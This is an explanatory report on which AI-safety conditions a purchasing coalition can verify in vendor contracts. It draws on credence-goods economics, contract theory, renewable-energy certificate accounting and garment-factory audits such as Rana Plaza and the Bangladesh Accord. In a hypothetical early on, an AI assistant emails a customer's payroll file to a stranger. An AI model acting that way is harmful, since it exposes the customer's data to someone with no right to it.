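# Which AI Safety Conditions Buyers Can Verify: What a Purchasing Coalition Can Demand from AI Vendors

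## What buyers can check and what they must take on trust

A buyer coalition is a group of customers that agree to set the same conditions for their suppliers. A condition here is something a vendor must do, prove or disclose to win or keep a contract. Electricity customers and clothing brands have made such demands for years. The companies and public bodies that buy artificial intelligence could do the same by jointly refusing to sign with any AI vendor (a company that sells access to AI models, or products built on them) that takes too little care over the risks of what it makes.

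A coalition that wants to cancel a contract or claim money back has to persuade a neutral party that the vendor broke its promise. This is difficult if the contract says only "The vendor shall develop its AI systems safely". Suppose one vendor cuts its testing before a release from six weeks to one, and nothing goes wrong. Another tests for the full six weeks, but its assistant still emails a customer's payroll file to a stranger. A third has a sixty-page safety policy that its engineers have never opened. Reasonable people could disagree about which of these vendors broke the contract.

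Economists have a vocabulary for this trouble, and most of it comes from thinking about much humbler purchases.

### Dresses, tuna and car repairs

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search qualities by inspecting a product before they buy it, but they can judge experience qualities only afterwards. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality.

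Nelson asked when a buyer can believe an advertisement. A shop gains little by exaggerating the style of its dresses, because customers see the dress before paying. The exaggeration helps the shop only up to the cost of the customer's trip. Buyers can't taste tuna before paying, so their main control is to stop buying the brand. That control is weaker, but it keeps some claims honest. A maker who calls his product a remedy for upset stomachs turns away people with athlete's foot, so he has little reason to make the claim unless the product suits stomachs. Nelson held that a claim to be the *most* soothing remedy carries no information, since the maker has a reason to say so even if his remedy is the least soothing on sale. An AI vendor's claim that "we take safety extremely seriously" is uninformative for the same reason.

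Repeat purchases cannot help a buyer who never learns what he got. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this case to Nelson's scheme, with repair services as a typical example. Economists now speak of credence goods, and a credence property is a quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying and using the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. The garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell the difference. Some evidence suggests that experts exploit this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person is a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, and a US Department of Transportation survey in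 which more than half of car repairs were judged unnecessary. Both figures are old, and physicians may differ from their patients in ways other than being hard to fool, but it is plausible that experts sell uninformed customers more than they need.

An AI product has qualities of all these sorts. A buyer can look up the price and the supported languages before signing, and can learn within a few months of use how often the system misreads an invoice. But correctly read invoices don't show whether the vendor trained on the buyer's data or how well it guards the model against theft. They also reveal little about the model's alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. The worst harms are also rare and may fall on people who aren't customers, so a buyer will very likely see two years without an incident even if the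 vendor is careless.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part to put the old one in the trunk. This is useful but limited, because the old part proves that the work was done, not that the car needed it. If the customer sees nothing of the repair and pays only if the car runs, the mechanic has to fix the car, but he can do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. If the customer gets the old part but can't judge whether the car needed the work, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he did not do. Instead, he does unnecessary work, provided the expensive job earns him more. This matters for anyone drafting conditions, because a seller who is prevented from cheating in one way will switch to another that the buyer can't check.

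A certifier with expertise and access examines what the buyer cannot see or could not interpret, then publishes a result. The buyer can read that result before signing, so the certificate is a search quality even though the property it covers remains a credence quality. The buyer must still trust the certifier.

Cheaper checking may not always be better for the buyer. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sets prices and recommends a treatment to a consumer, who can pay to verify the recommendation. The consumer gets no net benefit if verification is prohibitively expensive. The same is true if it is free, because the expert then captures the entire gain. Both sides benefit over a range of costs in between. The model has only one expert and one consumer, so it differs greatly from a market for AI services, and a coalition should probably conclude from it only that vendors will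 adjust their terms to the checking they expect.

### Knowing and proving

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements allocate pay, risk and control, distinguishes observable facts from verifiable ones. A fact is observable if the parties to the contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party such as a court or an arbitrator. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) explains that the usual phrase "observable but nonverifiable" describes something that all the contracting parties observe but a court does not.

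Even a fact that anyone could prove is no use to a buyer if the contract has no clause about it. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power station that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The station needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. Coal with a lot of ash costs less to mine but more to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Hart's other example, private prisons, is closer to AI procurement. American governments write detailed contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, work and education. Hart and two co-authors argued in 1997 that these contracts were still badly incomplete about guards' use of force and the quality of staff, so a contractor could comply and save money by hiring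 cheap, unqualified guards. They cited some evidence that private prisons were more violent. A coalition could easily write a long and careful list of AI safety conditions and still leave out one that matters.

Theorists have looked for ways around the problem of proof. Hart describes one from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, which works roughly as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration. A mine's true cost is 60 a tonne, and its manager claims 80. The power station may challenge her with its own figure of 60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and must decide whether to supply coal at the midpoint, 70. If her cost were 80, she would refuse because she would lose 10 on every tonne, and the station would pay a fine for its false challenge. Because her cost is 60, she accepts, which shows that she lied, and the station collects her fine. Knowing this in advance, she announces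 the true cost. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the scheme, Hart knew of no case in which anyone had used it. It also assumes that the buyer already knows the true cost and lacks only the proof. Buyers of AI are usually worse off, because they do not know how careful the vendor was.

Lind and Nyström (2007), in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, reject the idea that some facts are unverifiable by nature. They take the stock example of a university teacher's effort, which a head of department can supposedly see but not prove. The head knows that one teacher worked harder than another because he saw updated handouts, better course evaluations, and an exam that the lazier teacher copied from another university's website. A court could examine all of this evidence, and the department could have kept computer logs to document the rest. Lind and Nyström conclude that if effort turns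 out to be unprovable, the parties chose not to pay for proof when they signed the contract.

This is a useful corrective, and its practical advice is sound. A coalition should settle at signing which records the vendor must keep, because nobody can create last year's test logs after a dispute begins. But they give too little weight to the drawbacks. Their remedies include surveillance equipment to record conversations on the premises, which most departments would refuse for reasons other than price, and an AI vendor will likewise object to outsiders reading its internal messages. Their argument also assumes that somebody already observes the relevant facts, but if the vendor itself does not know whether its model is aligned, there is no observation for the logs to preserve.

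Legal scholars care more about what it would cost to prove a fact than about whether the fact is verifiable in the abstract. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) point out that the parties to a lawsuit establish facts indirectly, through what they call evidentiary proxies. The parties can write precise terms, which means choosing the proxies themselves and paying for the drafting up front. Or they can write vague terms such as "best efforts", which leave the choice of proxies to litigation and defer the expense until then. "Develop safely" is a vague term. In a dispute, the vendor would propose which activities amount to safe development and then produce evidence that it performed them, and the vendor holds nearly all the evidence.

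A coalition is therefore better off choosing its own indicators. An indicator is something people observe or measure in place of the quality buyers care about. The hard part is choosing indicators that a vendor cannot satisfy while neglecting everything else.

### What a vendor does and how safe the result is

Buyers can set conditions on a vendor's practices or on outcomes. Practices are what the vendor does, such as running certain tests before release, limiting which employees can copy the model, or reporting incidents within three days. Outcomes are how safe the result is. Car owners face the same choice when they hire a mechanic. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts sell honestly if customers can verify the treatment they received or if the expert is liable when a treatment proves inadequate. The result also depends on customers being alike and, in effect, staying with the expert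 who made the diagnosis.

Liability for outcomes is attractive because buyers need not understand how the vendor works. It suits cars because buyers notice when a car does not start. For AI, it suits ordinary failures, such as an assistant that emails out the payroll file, but it does much less about severe and unlikely ones. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year and no disaster happened, buyers could not observe that risk. If a disaster did happen, the damage might exceed what the vendor could pay.

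So a coalition will focus mostly on practices, which are easier to see and prove, though they are not the same as the results buyers want. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this gap in 1991, in a paper about employees who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can observe the results of only some. UNSW's explainer *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the example of a teacher who can work on test scores or on students' creativity. Pay that depends heavily on test scores pulls the teacher away from creativity, so the school should not tie pay too closely to the scores. An AI vendor with a limited safety staff faces the same problem when a large customer asks for one particular test report. If the condition displaces more valuable work, it can leave buyers worse off than having no condition.

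### Five questions for any condition

The same test applies to a clause about coal, factories or AI models.

1. Can an outsider observe an indicator? A meter counts megawatt-hours whatever the generator's owner says about them, whereas an outsider looking for "a culture of safety" has nothing in particular to look at.
2. Does the indicator track what buyers want? Vendors will improve whatever buyers measure, and that is worth paying for only if the quality behind the measure improves with it.
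3. Is the checker free and able to report failure? Factory audits have a long-standing problem with inspectors who take their fees from the factory, and even an honest inspector cannot report on a room that he never entered.
4. Does the finding survive changes to the product? A dress stays the same after the sale, but an AI vendor can replace the model behind a service overnight, and a test of the old model may mean little for the new one.
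5. Can the buyers prove a breach and punish it? A vendor weighs a penalty by the chance of having to pay it, so a breach that nobody can prove costs nothing.

A condition that fails on any one question is of little use. For example, an accurate test by an independent laboratory does little for buyers if their contract doesn't let them leave when the vendor fails it.

### What a certificate is worth

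Buyers can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate exactly how much their opinion of a vendor should change when it passes a check. To do this, they need to know the share of vendors that are careful, and the shares of careful and careless vendors that pass.

Take 200 vendors, half of them careful. Of the 100 careful ones, 95 pass. If 90 of the 100 careless ones pass as well, there are 185 certificates in circulation and careful vendors hold 95 of them. As a formula:

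P(careful | pass) = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The certificate raises the buyer's confidence that the vendor is careful from 50% to only 51%. If only 10 careless vendors pass, careful vendors hold 95 of the 105 certificates, and the buyer's confidence rises to about 90%. Careful vendors pass at the same 95% rate in both cases. Raising that rate to 100% would bring the buyer's confidence to only 53% with the weaker certificate.

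The starting share matters as well. In the table, 95% of careful vendors pass throughout.

| Careless vendors that pass | Confidence after a pass, if half of vendors are careful | Confidence after a pass, if one in five is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 66% | 32% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |

Collecting many weak certificates does not help much either. A buyer would need 42 independent certificates of the kind that 90% of careless vendors obtain to match one that only 10% obtain.

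A paperwork condition is a condition that a careless vendor can meet as easily as a careful one by producing a document. In the example's terms, the two kinds of vendor pass at the same or nearly the same rate, so the document should barely change the buyer's opinion of the vendor. One such condition is "The vendor shall maintain a written AI safety policy", which a careless vendor can meet by quickly writing one. The problem is how easy the condition is to meet, not the use of documents. The same clause would separate vendors much better if an outsider checked whether the engineers followed the policy and could report it if they didn't.

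Nobody tells buyers the pass rate among careless vendors, and certifiers have no reason to advertise a high one. Buyers can use the overall failure rate as a rough substitute. In the example, the weak check fails 15 of the 200 vendors and the strong check fails 95. A certifier that has never failed a vendor deserves suspicion, though careless vendors may have expected to fail and not applied. Buyers can also look at what happened later to vendors that passed.

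These rates will also change once money depends on them. If only 10% of careless vendors hold a certificate today, that may be because few of them have ever wanted it. When forty large customers start to require it, careless vendors will study the requirements, hire consultants and look for the cheapest way to pass, and some will find one that involves no extra care. The buyers should expect the 10% to rise and ask how far it could rise before the certificate stopped being worth its price.

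Members of a coalition can split the cost of checking, and a vendor that would ignore one customer's demands has to take those of forty seriously. But a coalition can't verify a property that no one has a way to check, which may include whether a model is aligned.

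## Renewable electricity certificates: counting megawatt-hours

Electricity buyers have come closer than most buyers to checking a claim about something they cannot see. A factory that pays extra for wind power gets the same current as its neighbour, because every plant on a grid feeds the same wires, so the origin of the power is a credence property. The generator therefore sells its electricity to the grid and separately sells a certificate for each megawatt-hour, whose owner may claim to have used renewable power. RE100, a coalition of companies that pledge to run entirely on renewable electricity, relies on such certificates to judge whether its members have met their pledge.

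### From the meter to the annual report

A megawatt-hour is the energy a thousand one-kilowatt heaters use in an hour, and it is the same quantity everywhere. When a wind farm sends power to the grid, a meter at the connection records how many megawatt-hours it delivers. The buyer pays by that reading, so the farm's owner would gain if the meter ran fast and the buyer would gain if it ran slow. Both therefore have a reason to want it calibrated.

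The meter reading goes to a registry, an organisation that keeps accounts of certificates much as a bank keeps accounts of money. The registry already has the wind farm's location, technology and start date on file, and it issues one certificate for the megawatt-hour. It issues certificates only against readings, so the owner can't get them for electricity the farm didn't generate. An owner could still enrol the same farm in two registries and collect two certificates for the same megawatt-hour, so registries typically require owners to declare that they haven't done this.

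Each certificate has a unique serial number and sits in one account at a time. If a wind farm sells a certificate to a broker, who sells it to a retail chain, the registry moves it from account to account, so neither seller can sell it again. The chain then asks the registry to retire the certificate, which permanently removes it from trade. To check the chain's claim, an auditor adds up the electricity use on its bills, say 50,000 megawatt-hours for the year, and compares the total with the number of retired certificates. According to Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, almost every corporate buyer of clean energy uses a registry, partly to keep two buyers from claiming the same unit.

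Retirement does not prevent all double counting, though. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), companies report two totals for their emissions from purchased electricity (scope 2). The location-based total uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based total includes credit for the certificates the company has bought.

Suppose a grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours, 40 from wind and 60 from gas, and each megawatt-hour of gas power emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The grid emits 24 tonnes, an average of 0.24 per megawatt-hour. Some customers buy certificates for all the wind power and report zero emissions. If the other customers multiply their 60 megawatt-hours by the grid average, they report 14.4 tonnes, and almost 10 tonnes go unreported because these customers have also taken credit for the wind.

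The remedy is a residual mix, an emission rate for only the power that nobody has claimed. In the example it is 0.4, which brings the total back to 24 tonnes. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to stop companies from using the grid average in their market-based totals. For power not covered by certificates or a similar claim, they would have to use a residual mix or, if there is none, the rate for fossil power. The package of changes was largely unpopular, but this was one of the parts with more support.

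### Whether the purchase changed anything

A company that retires 50,000 certificates has shown that renewable plants generated 50,000 megawatt-hours and that no one else has retired the certificates for them. Customers who read "100% renewable" on its website probably also assume that the company's money put clean power on the grid that would not otherwise have been generated. A purchase has this property, called additionality, if the new generation or the cut in emissions would not have happened without it.

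A dam built in 1965 might earn, in round numbers, $50 for a megawatt-hour of power and $1 for the certificate. It would run without the extra dollar. The chain of shops can buy 50,000 of its certificates for $50,000 and, without anyone committing fraud, report no emissions from its electricity, while every power plant on the grid runs as it did before. Certificates can lead to new plants if they are scarce enough for developers to count on the income, but this is doubtful where there is a glut. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that some respondents cited an EU study of oversupply in the European certificate market.

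A power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for a plant's output, is better evidence than a certificate that the buyer led to a new plant being built, because the developer can show the contract to a bank before building anything. Even then, another buyer might have signed if this one had not, and metering the plant's output can't show whether one would have. Other willing buyers may well be common at the moment, since Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that data centre companies' demand is pushing up the price of solar and wind contracts.

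So a company that bought the cheapest certificates on the market and a company whose contract paid for a new wind farm can both report 100% renewable electricity. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) estimates how much this matters, using data on 115 companies. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate climate goals against climate science, had approved the targets of all 115. The companies reported their own emissions, electricity use and certificate purchases to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data (University of Edinburgh, *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds*).

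The researchers recalculated the companies' combined scope 2 emissions from 2015 to 2019 without the reductions that came from certificates. Certificates accounted for most of the reported fall, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The real cut was closer to 10%, which Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* describes as only barely in line with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. The study also found that 42% of the companies' pledged scope 2 cuts would not reflect any real reduction unless the accounting changed, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*.

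These numbers exclude certificate purchases because the study assumed they are unlikely to cut emissions. It did not trace any certificate to a plant to check whether the money had helped to build it. The assumption seems about right for the dam, but if some of the purchases did help to finance new plants, the real cut was larger than 10%.

SBTi replied that the problem extended beyond its own programme and that the best solution was to revise the accounting rules for everyone, Bloomberg reported. Many respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation defended certificates more directly. They said the market-based total already works as intended, because it is supposed to record what a company bought, not which power it physically used. That defence of the accounting is coherent, but it does not help a buyer who wanted lower emissions.

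Stricter certificate rules would make some companies' climate results look worse and others' look better. *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (*Environmental Research Letters*, 2025) gives its main finding in its title, but it also identifies a small subset whose results would improve because they had over time replaced doubtful certificates with ones that would satisfy stricter rules. Some buyers evidently can tell good certificates from bad ones, but the present rules give them no credit for this.

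### Matching by the hour and by the grid

The GHG Protocol's present rules date from 2015 and require certificates to match a company's electricity use "as close as possible" in time. In practice companies compare annual totals. Its proposed revision would make large organisations match certificates to use hour by hour, and would count only plants that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. The hourly score for a company would be:

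hourly match = (sum over all hours of the smaller of use and certificates) / (total use)

A data centre might use 1 megawatt-hour every hour, day and night, and buy certificates from a solar farm that generates 3 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. It uses 24 megawatt-hours a day and buys certificates for 24, so it can claim 100% renewable electricity. If certificates had to match use hour by hour, only one would count in each of the eight sunny hours and none in the other sixteen, so its score would be 8/24, or 33%.

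Large companies already use different standards for clean electricity. Meta told S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026) that it has matched all its electricity use with clean energy since 2020, but it compares worldwide annual totals, whereas Google aims for clean power around the clock. Both claims describe something real, but a reader would have trouble seeing the difference.

Location matters for a similar reason. Some respondents cited reports that Norway sells certificates to the rest of Europe for several times as much electricity as its cables could carry there. Even if the registry makes no errors, buyers can claim to use electricity that could not have reached them.

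Hourly certificates need registries that can record the hour when the electricity was generated. Google promotes these certificates and has bid in every monthly auction on the main US marketplace, which launched in October 2025. It says trading there rose 437% in the first year, presumably from a low base. Buyers paid more for evening hours, which could encourage storage. One of five large registry operators that received grants to upgrade their systems had finished by late 2026, and Google expects the rest to finish in early 2027.

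None of this would establish additionality. The 1965 dam could do well under the new rules if it were on the right grid, because it can run at night. A few respondents noted that the proposal lacked an incrementality rule, which would count only newer plants, and said this limited its benefits.

The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses. People rated each proposal from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as support, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as little or no support.

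| Respondents | Hourly matching: support / little or none | Local supply: support / little or none |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% / 70% | 30% / 59% |
| Companies | 12% / 82% | 19% / 71% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 49% / 45% | 55% / 36% |
| Data and software providers | 81% / 19% | 80% / 15% |

The respondents have a financial stake in the outcome. The companies would have to pay for the extra work, and the software providers (about twenty of them) would presumably get some of the money.

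Most of those who raised concerns about cost expected far more internal administration, much higher bills from outside services and more expensive certificates. The estimates they cited for certificates vary enormously. One set of models put the rise in procurement costs at 50% to 200%, and the Brattle Group's estimates ranged from $1 to $255 per megawatt-hour more than annual matching. Another respondent cited models in which companies in certain markets matched 70% to 95% of their hours at a small premium or even a saving. Respondents on both sides cited Princeton's modelling. The figures may be compatible, since the last few hours to be matched, when clean power is scarce, are the expensive ones, and the proposal would not force anyone to reach 100%. A company could keep its current purchases and report a lower share of hours matched.

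The objection that should worry buyers most is that the new rules could reduce investment in new wind farms. Today a chain with shops on eight grids can pool their demand and sign one contract big enough to finance a new plant. In pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026), Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying energy, said that the new rules would effectively prevent this pooling and that most corporate buyers lack the staff and software to cope. Among respondents who opposed the local-supply rule, 75% feared a shift from long-term contracts to spot purchases of certificates. If they are right, more exact measurement would lead to less new clean power on the grid. Supporters predict the opposite, that clean power will sell for more in the hours when it is scarce and so draw investment into storage and steady sources of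 clean power. Neither side has much evidence from a market where many companies had to match their electricity use with clean power by the hour.

The objectors have won at least a delay. Sixty-six organisations asked the GHG Protocol to make hourly matching optional (Morrison, 2026, *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions Hourly Matching*), and in July 2026 its standards board called for more work on several alternative ways of reporting. The GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It now plans a fresh consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). SBTi has made hourly matching optional for the time being, according to Trellis, but it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation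 hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). That seems a sensible compromise, because disclosing the match costs companies much less than improving it.

The GHG Protocol is also working on additionality, or something close to it. Its *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) covers methods for estimating how much an action changes emissions. These methods weigh the effect on existing plants, some of which run less when new clean power arrives, against the effect on which plants investors build next. Companies would report the result separately from their certificate totals, so each number would at least be labeled correctly. But the estimate depends on what would have happened without the action, which can't be observed. Some respondents doubted that such figures would satisfy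 an auditor.

### Certificates and the five questions

Certificates do well on four of the five questions from the previous section. An outsider can observe the indicator by reading the meter and the registry. The checker, a registry, earns fees but has little room to cheat because it copies readings and doesn't judge the wind farm. The finding also lasts, because nothing the owner does in April can change what the farm generated in March.

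Proving a breach is easy too. Suppose a supply contract requires an electricity retailer to retire 50,000 certificates by 31 March, and it retires 38,000. An arbitrator needs only the registry's list to find that 12,000 are missing, and their market price is a reasonable starting point for damages. Outside checks on companies' own reports are also likely to increase. California's first compulsory scope 1 and 2 reports (scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions) were due in November 2026, and lawyers expect the state to require limited assurance, a light form of audit, from next year, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026).

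Megawatt-hours can be counted precisely, but the count is only an indicator of the cleaner air that buyers want. Better meters would not help, because even an exact count can rise without the air getting cleaner. AI vendors sell nothing that outsiders can count so precisely. For each measure it considers, a coalition of AI customers should therefore ask how a vendor could raise the number without taking more care, just as the chain of shops raised its count by buying from the dam without making the air cleaner.

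Electricity buyers can narrow the gap by accepting certificates only from plants that are on their own grid and started up after the contract was signed. The registry records both facts. These conditions exclude the 1965 dam, but they still allow a new wind farm that the developer had already decided to build. The buyer would have to look at the project's financing to find that out.

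## Factory inspections: visible conditions and who pays the inspector

Unlike an electricity meter, which runs all year, a factory inspector visits for a few days. Clothing brands have relied on such visits for more than two decades to check their suppliers' factories. These are usually social audits, in which an auditing firm compares a factory's safety, pay, hours and treatment of workers with a private code of conduct.

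An auditor can check some factory conditions directly. Anyone can count the exits and try the doors. An electrician can open a fuse box, and a structural engineer can measure a column and calculate whether it will carry the sewing machines above it. Payroll records are also easy to inspect, but the factory writes them, and a manager who pays less than the minimum wage can keep a false set for auditors. Forced overtime is hard to find if the time cards are false and workers are afraid to talk. An auditor is also unlikely to see a manager threaten to sack a union member, or to see an unregistered workshop across town that is sewing part of the order.

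Buyers contribute to some of these hidden problems. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) surveyed 223 garment suppliers in Bangladesh and found that buyers had cut the time they allowed for an order from 93 days to 86 since 2011. A buyer who shortens a deadline at the last minute can push a factory into forced overtime or undeclared subcontracting, which the buyer's own code probably forbids.

### A certified factory in Karachi

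On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed about 260 people. The German discounter KiK was its main customer and perhaps its only one, according to ECCHR, a human rights organisation that brings legal cases. Three weeks before the fire, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard owned by the non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI). The standard covers nine areas, including health and safety.

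A local subcontractor, RI&CA, did the audit. It ran from 22 June to 5 July, with ten days on site, and recorded enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets, according to a RINA statement in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. But the fire trapped hundreds of workers in a building with barred windows and only one open exit, and the audits had reported neither problem, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*. SAI later found that the factory had kept the auditors out of parts of the building and that they had missed falsified documents.

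In its defence, RINA said the factory met the standard during the audit but no longer did two months later (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published the statement). That could be true of some safety measures. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up the fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. If so, the auditors counted the extinguishers correctly but learned nothing about other days. It is harder to believe that the factory barred its windows and lost its fire exits in two months. The certificate was no use to KiK's customers, because it was either wrong when RINA issued it or out of date within weeks.

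Some people in Karachi blame sabotage, including Zubair Motivala, a former president of an industrial association there, who is quoted in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*. Whether they are right matters a great deal for who should go to prison, but less for the audit, since workers need a way out of a burning building whoever started the fire.

SAI at first held RINA solely responsible, then banned the subcontracting of SA8000 audits in Pakistan. In 2018 survivors' groups complained to Italy's OECD contact point, which mediates disputes about the conduct of multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

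### The audits at Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the eight-storey Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,135 workers and injuring more than 2,000. It housed five garment factories, although its architect had planned it for shops and offices. The owners had added the top four floors without a permit.

Two of the factories had been audited under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme run by a business association. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* says that those audits identified no safety risks. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, a factory in the building, a few months before the disaster. TÜV later said that it had used the BSCI's procedures, which did not cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). The French firm Bureau Veritas had carried out audits for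 the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Victims sued in Canada, but the courts dismissed their claims. According to the court record, Loblaw had not expressly asked for a structural assessment, and the auditors were not structural engineers (BTW Media).

A social audit that leaves out a building's structure can't show whether the building will stand, and an auditor hired to read payroll records has a reasonable excuse for not measuring columns. But the danger in this building was visible to anyone who looked. A television channel broadcast pictures of the cracks the day before the collapse.

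The audit may also have missed problems within its scope. In *More for show than safety*, ECCHR accuses TÜV Rheinland of failing to report child labour, forced overtime, discrimination against women and the absence of trade unions at Phantom Apparel. These are allegations from one of the auditor's critics, but they describe the sort of abuses that inspectors miss most easily on a short visit.

### The Bangladesh Accord

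Less than three weeks after the collapse, clothing brands and trade unions drew up the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. Forty brands joined at the start, and 220 had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

Under the contract, factories no longer chose their inspector. A steering committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time. Brands and unions each held up to three seats on the committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, chose a neutral chair. The committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of the inspector's malfeasance or incompetence. The brands paid for this in proportion to how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh,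 up to $500,000 a year each.

After an inspection, the inspector had two weeks to send a written report to the factory, its safety committee, the brands and any unions there, and at most six weeks to publish it. The brands then had to make the factory carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If it refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. They also had to agree to prices that let the factory afford the repairs, or help in some other way, such as with a loan. A union that thought a brand was failing these duties could take the dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then to binding arbitration.

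Factories that together made up to about 35% of a brand's volume, typically those with occasional orders, needed only a limited first inspection unless that inspection found them to be high risk.

By March 2018, according to Anner, the inspectors had found 131,953 hazards at 1,621 factories and verified the repair of 97,235, or 74%. At 50 factories, the buildings were weak enough to need temporary evacuation. The programme cost about $11 million a year, just under $7,000 a factory, not counting repairs. In 2017 each factory could expect a visit from an engineer every three to four months (FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*). The Accord had also barred its member brands from buying from 96 factories that had failed to make repairs.

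Inspections continue under a successor agreement. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 hazards as of 30 June 2026. Inspectors have verified repairs to 81% of these hazards. The figure rises to 88% when it includes roughly 11,000 repairs that factories say are ready for inspection but nobody has yet checked. Publishing both figures is a good practice that other certifiers could copy. The 81% can't be compared with Anner's 74% because the list of factories and the method of calculation have changed.

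Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the arbitration clause twice, bringing claims against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. The cases concerned whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed terms that made the repairs affordable (IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear both claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They set a hearing for March 2018, but both brands settled before then. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, at most about $13,000 each, plus $300,000 to a fund for workers (IndustriALL).

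The settlements show that brands took the clause seriously enough to pay. Because the cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand must pay to make its suppliers' repairs affordable. They also kept both brands' names confidential, so shoppers could not avoid those brands. The hearing came twenty months after the first claim, which is slow for workers exposed to hazards such as bad wiring.

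The Accord's critics and some of its admirers have other complaints. Anner, a self-described admirer, found that 1,247 factories were behind schedule in 2018 and that 823 still lacked an adequate fire alarm system. He also found that brands had cut the prices they paid Bangladeshi suppliers by 13% since Rana Plaza, which made repairs harder to fund. Over the same years real wages fell, and violations of the right to organise rose by 12% between 2012 and 2015. The Accord could act on union rights only in some cases, such as when managers punished a union for raising a safety problem. The original programme did not cover boilers. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*, the Accord added a boiler pilot only after a boiler exploded at a factory. In 2026 boiler repairs were still far behind the rest.

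Nobody knows what would have happened to these factories without the Accord. The disaster also led to a separate scheme by North American companies and a government programme for the remaining export factories, and some owners would presumably have made repairs anyway. But factory doors had stayed locked through years of voluntary audits, and most of the 97,235 repairs are hard to explain without the threat to stop buying.

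### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Accord changed too many things at once to show how much depends on who hires the inspector, but there are other grounds to suspect that it matters. One social auditor said that the industry goes "as far as the brands want us to go", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges "systemic failures of corporate-controlled social auditing"*. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

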